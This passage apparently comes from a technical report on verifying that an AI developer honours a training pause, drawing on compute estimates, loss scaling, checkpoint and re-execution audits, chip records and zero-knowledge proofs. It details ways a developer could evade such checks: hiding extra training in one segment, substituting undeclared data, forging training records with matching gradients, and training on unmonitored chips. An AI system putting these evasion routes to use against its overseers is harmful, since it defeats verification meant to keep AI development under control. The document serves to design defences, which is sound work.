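Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common measure of training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on research compute.

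| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies' totals come from their stock-market filings, and the final-run costs are estimates for all three companies. The shares are also of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller. Even so, about 90% of OpenAI's total went to work that a comparison of two released models wouldn't detect.

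In a pause, that work could take several forms:

- The developer trains the snapshot in five different directions and keeps the best result. The delta comes from one branch, and the compute went into five.
- It tries 20 learning rates in short runs, each a tenth as long as the final one. The search then costs twice as much as the run it was for.
- It generates synthetic training data and throws most of it away. If a model of the same size writes ten tokens for each one the developer keeps, that takes 20 operations per weight, against six for training on the kept token once.
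- It trains a separate model, such as a grader or a secret teacher, which it never presents.

Some of the compute may not be the developer's own. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on.

A promise not to train a particular model further does not cover experiments on other models. But the developer learns from those experiments which training recipes work, and it can start its next large run with that knowledge on the day the pause ends. A promise meant to slow the developer's progress has to cover the experiments too, and comparing weights cannot measure them.

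### Reading compute from test loss

Since the weights reveal so little about compute, a checker could work backwards from what the model can do. The best-studied measure of ability is test loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not trained on. For a fixed recipe (the same architecture, data mix and optimizer), test loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, which researchers call a scaling law. In a simple version,

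loss = a · C^(−0.05)

where a is a constant for the recipe. Suppose the developer spent 10^25 FLOP on the snapshot, whose test loss is 2.00, and the later model's is 1.96. To get from one to the other, compute has to grow by a factor of (2.00/1.96)^20, which is about 1.5. The developer therefore spent at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP more. This is a minimum because the curve describes a well-run training, and a wasteful one would need more compute for the same loss.

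Re-parameterization doesn't change the loss reading, because loss depends only on the model's outputs. Measuring loss could also reveal a secret teacher, which comparing weights can't. If a student that started from the snapshot became much better at predicting ordinary text after a declared 1,000 updates, the checker would have good reason to ask where the improvement came from.

However, this estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. If the later model's true loss were 1.98, the extra compute would be 22% instead of 50%, and at 1.94 it would be 84%.

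Epoch AI uses a similar method when a developer discloses almost nothing, with benchmark scores in place of loss. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier. Epoch AI advises fitting the curves to models with similar algorithmic efficiency, which is hard to do when the unknown model's training recipe is secret.

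### Better recipes break the lower bound

A scaling law gives a minimum amount of compute only for the recipe it was fitted to. With better data or a better optimizer, a developer can reach the same loss with less compute. If a new recipe needed a third as much compute for the same improvement, the 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would fall to about 1.7 × 10^24. A checker who still used the larger figure would accuse the developer of training that never happened.

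Real curves can change abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the test loss of the company's base models (models after pretraining and before any RL) on a private set of code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing some of the work. The chart plots loss against time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from extra compute and how much from better methods, which a checker would need to know.

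Pachocki proposes that developers agree on loss limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. One common objection is that companies use different test sets and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. thezvi raises this objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but also reports that Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, where it scored 0.819. The problem is mostly absent in a pause, because the checker has both models and can test them on the same fresh text.

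A more serious worry is that developers can game loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a loss limit but prefer other proposals, partly for this reason. They say one could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be very high.

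### Loss misses what RL adds

Pretraining loss also gives no upper bound on compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this loss is a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the RL stage. A developer could spend any amount of compute on RL without changing the loss. OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, adds a great deal of ability without lowering the loss.

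OpenAI's history shows how much training base-model loss can miss. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training (all the training after pretraining) and from more RL compute. This fits fairly well with thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, in which loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A checker who relied on base-model loss would have inferred almost no extra compute over a period in which OpenAI's models improved greatly.

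Benchmark scores reflect RL, but they can't be reliably converted into an amount of compute, because the ability a developer gains per unit of post-training compute varies too much. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that RL scales surprisingly poorly and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought. If Ord is right, a developer could use a lot of compute on RL and gain little at a fixed answer length, so a modest rise in scores wouldn't rule out a huge run. Kourabi and Patel are more optimistic about the gains from RL compute, but their account also involves a lot of it.

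Small amounts of training can also produce large gains. The students in *Beyond Owls* and *TextSeal* learned skills from stronger teachers with little training. A checker who converted those gains into FLOP using a curve fitted to pretraining would greatly overestimate the students' own training.

### What a compute limit does for a pause

Suppose an agreement lets the developer use 10^22 FLOP for safety patches, a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP it used to pretrain the snapshot. For a 70-billion-weight model, that still allows about 24 billion tokens of ordinary training, nearly five times as many as Code Llama's instruction stage used, and the developer could use all of it for hacking exercises.

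How much ability a given amount of compute adds depends heavily on the snapshot. OpenAI describes post-training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already put into the model, and says that GPT-4's knack for chain-of-thought reasoning led the company to develop reasoning models. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor's researchers also found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from RL. So the same small amount of compute may add more ability to a strong snapshot than to a weak one, and developers will mostly want to pause strong ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 came from post-training on the same base model.

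Some gains need no training compute. A developer can let the model think longer before it answers, or give it better tools, without changing the committed weights.

A pause meant to hold back dangerous abilities therefore needs ability tests alongside its compute limit. The checker can run the snapshot and the later model on the same hacking tasks, with the same tools and thinking time, and see whether the later model does better. Those tests will miss any skill that nobody thought to include, which is a reason to keep the compute limit.

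## What training records and re-execution add

A pause agreement can require the developer to keep evidence beyond the two sets of weights. The easiest kinds to check take a few minutes of computing, and the hardest would need new equipment in data centres.

### Repeating a declared change exactly

The checker can confirm a declared quantization by repeating the rounding and comparing hashes. A model with 70 billion weights in bfloat16 fills a 140-gigabyte file, so this takes minutes. If the hashes match, no training went into the later file. This is one of the rare cases in which the checker can put an upper bound on the amount of training. For quantization methods that choose their rounding by running sample texts through the model, the developer also has to provide those texts.

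The checker can also repeat a declared safety patch, which takes about as much computation as the original patch, but two runs usually end at slightly different weights even when both are done as declared. A chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the order affects the result because the chip rounds after every addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

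Developers can fix the order, but this slows the computation. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight chips in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. There is still no fast method for some ways of splitting larger models across chips.

For a patch of 1,000 updates, a slowdown of that size hardly matters. The agreement could require the developer to train patches this way and to save the batches, the random seeds and the optimizer's starting state. An inspector could then repeat the run and check whether the result has the same hash as the later model. A match proves that the snapshot and the declared recipe are enough to produce the later model. Hidden training could then have influenced the model only through the choice of recipe and data, for example if a secretly trained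 teacher model wrote the answers in the training data.

### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

For longer training, the developer can save checkpoints at fixed intervals and publish each one's hash the same day. Developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs.

Checkpoints raise the lower bound even if nobody repeats the training, because the checker can apply the step-length inequality to each stretch and add up the results. In the earlier example, 10,000 random steps of one learning rate each moved a weight by only 100 learning rates, which gave a bound of 86 updates under a cap of 1.16 learning rates per update. With a checkpoint every 100 updates, the weight moves about 10 learning rates per stretch, and the 100 stretches add up to 1,000 learning rates, which implies at least 860 updates. A developer that wants its training to look short won't volunteer checkpoints,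 so the agreement has to set the schedule in advance.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested whether checkpoints can expose undeclared training. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 updates, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. The checker in their scheme receives a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data in order, the code and the checkpoints.

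Their cheapest test relies on a model's short-lived memory of its training data. For a passage of text, they define

memorization = average loss on fresh text − loss on the passage

If the loss is 3.00 on fresh text and 2.90 on the passage, the memorization is 0.10. Memorization peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage and then fades, so the checker can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the developer says came just before it. With 1% of the data, this test and a check of the data order use about 1.3% of the original training compute.

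The test catches invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues simulated a developer that stopped training after the fifth checkpoint and filled the gap to the final model with blends of the two. The blends had a smooth loss curve but showed no memorization of the data that supposedly produced them. The researchers also simulated a transcript that switched to a different training run after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the switch, and the checkpoints after it showed no memorization of data from before it. During a pause, a secret run would probably start from the same snapshot as the declared one, so its model would still show memorization of the older data, and the jump could be smaller.

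### Undeclared data in one segment

The most relevant experiment for a pause is the one in which Choi and colleagues trained on data that the transcript left out. They picked a single segment of 1,000 updates, either the first, the tenth or the eighteenth, and added one of two things:

- 50% more web text of the same kind, about as much data as 500 extra updates would use;
- 5% more data of a different kind, code from GitHub, or about 50 updates' worth.

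The memorization test missed both because it examines only the declared passages, and the model had trained on all of those. A plot of how far the weights moved between checkpoints showed a spike at the altered segment. Retraining that segment from its starting checkpoint on the declared data produced weights that were further from the reported weights than the results of repeated honest runs were from each other.

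A developer can avoid the spike by replacing some of the declared data with undeclared data, keeping the total the same. Choi and colleagues have a separate test for skipped data. It measures how much the model's memorization of each passage rose during the segment and finds the level that 10% of fresh passages fall below. If only 3% of the declared passages fall below that level, the developer skipped at most about 30% (3/10) of them. This is an upper bound on missing training, and the checker still needs one on extra training.

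Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They would also miss small direct edits to the weights, and a developer might be able to hide large changes by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported. The protocol doesn't cover RL, because it requires the developer to fix the data in advance, and in RL the model generates much of its own data as it trains. So it couldn't have checked the RL training that OpenAI paused in August.

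### Re-running a sample of segments

Retraining a segment is the strongest of these tests because it doesn't depend on guessing what the developer hid. Let V be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W the reported checkpoint at the end and Ŵ the result of the checker's own run from V. Then

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / (½ · (‖Ŵ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖))

The error is the distance between the two runs' endpoints divided by the average distance the runs moved. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The checker accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which it sets by repeating honest segments and measuring how much the results differ.

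Repeating every segment costs as much as the original training, so the checker will usually sample. If the developer altered f of n segments and the checker repeats k at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 100 segments, 5 of them altered, and 10 checks, the checker misses all five 58% of the time.

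| Altered segments out of 100 | Chance that 10 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 20 | 90% | 13 |

A developer hiding extra training would therefore put it all in one segment. That tends to produce a spike in the weight movement, so the checker can see which segment to examine, but the spike is smaller when there is less extra training.

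### SciCheck

In November 2026, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how well random checks work in practice. They designed the system for scientists who verify each other's training runs, and it works like this:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 updates. For each one, they save the starting weights, the optimizer's state, the order of the batches and the final weights.
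2. After each epoch, they hash these files, hash the hashes together until one remains, and publish that last hash, called a Merkle root. They can later open a single file and prove with a few of the intermediate hashes that it belonged to the set.
3. A random number that didn't exist before publication determines which segments the verifier will check.
4. The verifier reruns those segments, usually 10 of them, and rejects the run if any error exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance is usually ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments.

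The researchers tested three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some of the simulated cheats stopped training early and invented the rest of the record. If a share s of the segments is fake, the chance that k checks all miss the fake ones is at most (1 − s)^k.

| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted maximum that pass 10 checks | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
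| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fake runs passed. In 21 of those, the randomly chosen checks missed every fake segment. In the other, a check landed on a segment in which 35 of the 50 updates were real, and its error of 0.58 was within that network's tolerance of 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks would catch 95% of the runs with a tenth of the record invented.

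They also tried to detect fakes without rerunning anything, using only statistics the scientist reported about each gradient. Invented records that copied real statistics looked almost exactly like honest ones. For verifying a pause, this suggests that logs of loss curves and gradient sizes add little unless the checker can repeat some of the computation behind them.

Rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because the verifier also trains a reference model. The system remains a prototype. Nguyen and colleagues didn't implement the ledger for the published hashes or test the system against forgers who design records to survive re-execution. They also note that the protocol doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. Without that rule,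 a developer could document one run and present the result of another.

In SciCheck's fabricated runs, the claimed training never happened, whereas a developer breaking a pause hides training that did happen. Re-execution can expose this hidden training only if it took place inside a segment that the developer declared.

### Different data, nearly the same weights

A record that passes re-execution may still be false. Suppose a model has two weights, and a batch of two examples gives the gradients (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.3). Their average is (0.3, −0.1). Two other examples, with gradients (1.0, 0.2) and (−0.4, −0.4), give the same average and so the same update. A developer could train on the first pair and list the second in the training record.

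In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues described this problem, called forgeability, while studying requests to delete personal data. If a company can find other batches that lead to nearly the same weights, it can present a training record that omits the person's data without retraining the model. In a pause, a developer might train on hacking exercises and then search for harmless texts with similar gradients to list in the record instead.

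Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 that the result depends on what counts as the same weights. They gave conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same checkpoint, and all the checkpoints they tested met those conditions. Small errors also grew as training continued. This is another reason to require bit-for-bit repeatable training, since a forger then has to match the weights exactly instead of only coming within a tolerance. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and at 0.84 the rerun could miss by most of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

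Choi and colleagues make forging harder by preventing the developer from choosing the order of the training data. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result to get the order. A forger has to know the current weights to find examples with the right gradient, but adding or changing even one example reshuffles the whole dataset, so the model would be trained on that example at different weights. The researchers know of no efficient way around this but haven't proved that none exists.

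The literature describes another trick, choosing starting weights close to the desired result. The snapshot's hash already blocks this because the developer has to start from W0.

### Undeclared training and the count of chips

Even if the developer's records are honest and the checker successfully repeats every segment, the developer could have trained another copy of the snapshot on other chips. The records would look the same, because they describe only the declared run. Shavit similarly points out that publishing hashed transcripts of its large runs would not prove that a company hadn't trained other models as well.

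To get a useful upper bound, the checker can take the ceiling set by the number of chips and subtract the compute it can verify:

undeclared compute ≤ chips · peak speed · time − verified compute

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. If the checker verifies how 95% of that capacity was used, the remaining 5% is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 60 times the 10^22 FLOP allowed for safety patches in the previous section. To reduce the remainder to 10^22 FLOP, the checker has to account for about 99.92% of the capacity. Even then, missing eight other chips would break the bound, since they could perform nearly another 10^22 FLOP in two weeks.

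Shavit proposes that chips keep records of training. At random moments, firmware on each chip would save a copy of the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and record a hash of that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. These records could include weights from any model, such as one from an abandoned run or a secret teacher, which comparing only the snapshot and the later model would miss.

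To know which chips to sample, the inspector would need a directory of who owns each one. Shavit thinks this is feasible because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Shavit's example assumes that each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. For large fleets and small runs, his formula is then approximately

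inspections per year ≈ 365 · 2.3 · C / (0.95 · D)

where C is the number of chips the developer owns and D is the number of days one chip would need for the run. The 2.3 comes from the 90% target, and 0.95 is the chance that a chip saves its weights at least once in 30 days. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, an owner of 1,000 chips would face 243 inspections a year.

The method works much less well for small runs. If the limit is 10^22 FLOP, one chip running at 10^15 operations per second takes about 116 days to reach it. For a developer with 10,000 chips, the formula gives about 76,000 inspections a year, or more than seven per chip. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because weights saved during the first 10^22 FLOP would look like permitted training.

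The other obstacle is that companies use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knows of no simple way to distinguish training from other jobs on a chip, so some chips would have to be exempt. As of 2023, developers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that his design requires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists chip-use verification among the tools that still need significant research and development.

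### Zero-knowledge proofs

The methods above require the developer to reveal weights and data, at least inside a secure facility. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could convince the checker that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what such systems can do today. One proves a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Another, VeriLoRA, proves one LoRA update of a model that size in about 250 seconds. At that speed, a 1,000-update patch would take one chip nearly three days to prove. Both systems replace the chip's arithmetic with a fixed-point approximation, so the computation they prove differs slightly from the one that took place.

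Other proofs deliberately certify less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed objective value on inputs chosen by an auditor. This proof takes little compute because the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but a checker couldn't use the proof to learn how long training lasted.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for auditing pretraining at the largest scale. The developer would commit in advance to the starting weights, data and training procedure, and publish hashes of intermediate results at every update. A device on the cables between computers would separately record their traffic. The auditor would later pick random updates, and the developer would prove that the hashes and traffic for those updates match the declared procedure.

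For a pause, the most useful part is a counter of operations that each proof carries forward:

F(t) = F(t−1) + operations in update t, with F(t) ≤ limit

Each update of a 70-billion-weight model on a million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP. With a limit of 10^22 FLOP, the developer could prove about 23,800 updates, and the next proof would fail. Extra updates would show up as extra traffic on the cables. The limit would be an upper bound for the machines under observation, though the sampling would usually miss a single altered update.

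No complete version of this system exists yet. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they estimate it would add 2% to 10% to training costs in the simplest setup. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has proved a full language model's gradient computation in the chip's own arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. The design also leaves out RL, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights on each token. They suggest starting the RL extension with tasks that simple rules can grade, such as mathematics and code. The developer would commit to the random seeds so that the proof could also cover how the model generated its attempts.

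### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside the company can now check some things that would otherwise need new hardware. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment. Both promises were voluntary, and their value for a pause depends on what the evaluators can see. Evaluators who see only the declared patch and its records know no more than an outside checker, but those who can also read the logs of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, can look for jobs that the company didn't declare.

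Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes auditors of this kind. As a precedent, he cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He thinks record-keeping with disclosure on request would be easier to introduce but would give weaker evidence. He also suggests testing new models for unexplained gains in ability, though he treats a gain only as a reason to investigate.

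Logs can contain trade secrets, so a company may not want evaluators to read all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes having an AI system examine the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. It rates the idea as moderately feasible within one to four years, provided the system is capable enough and hard to trick.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because evaluators and chip records cover only sites that the authorities know about. Small ones may be impossible to find. He cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective tools against covert projects. A law could copy the US securities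 regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.
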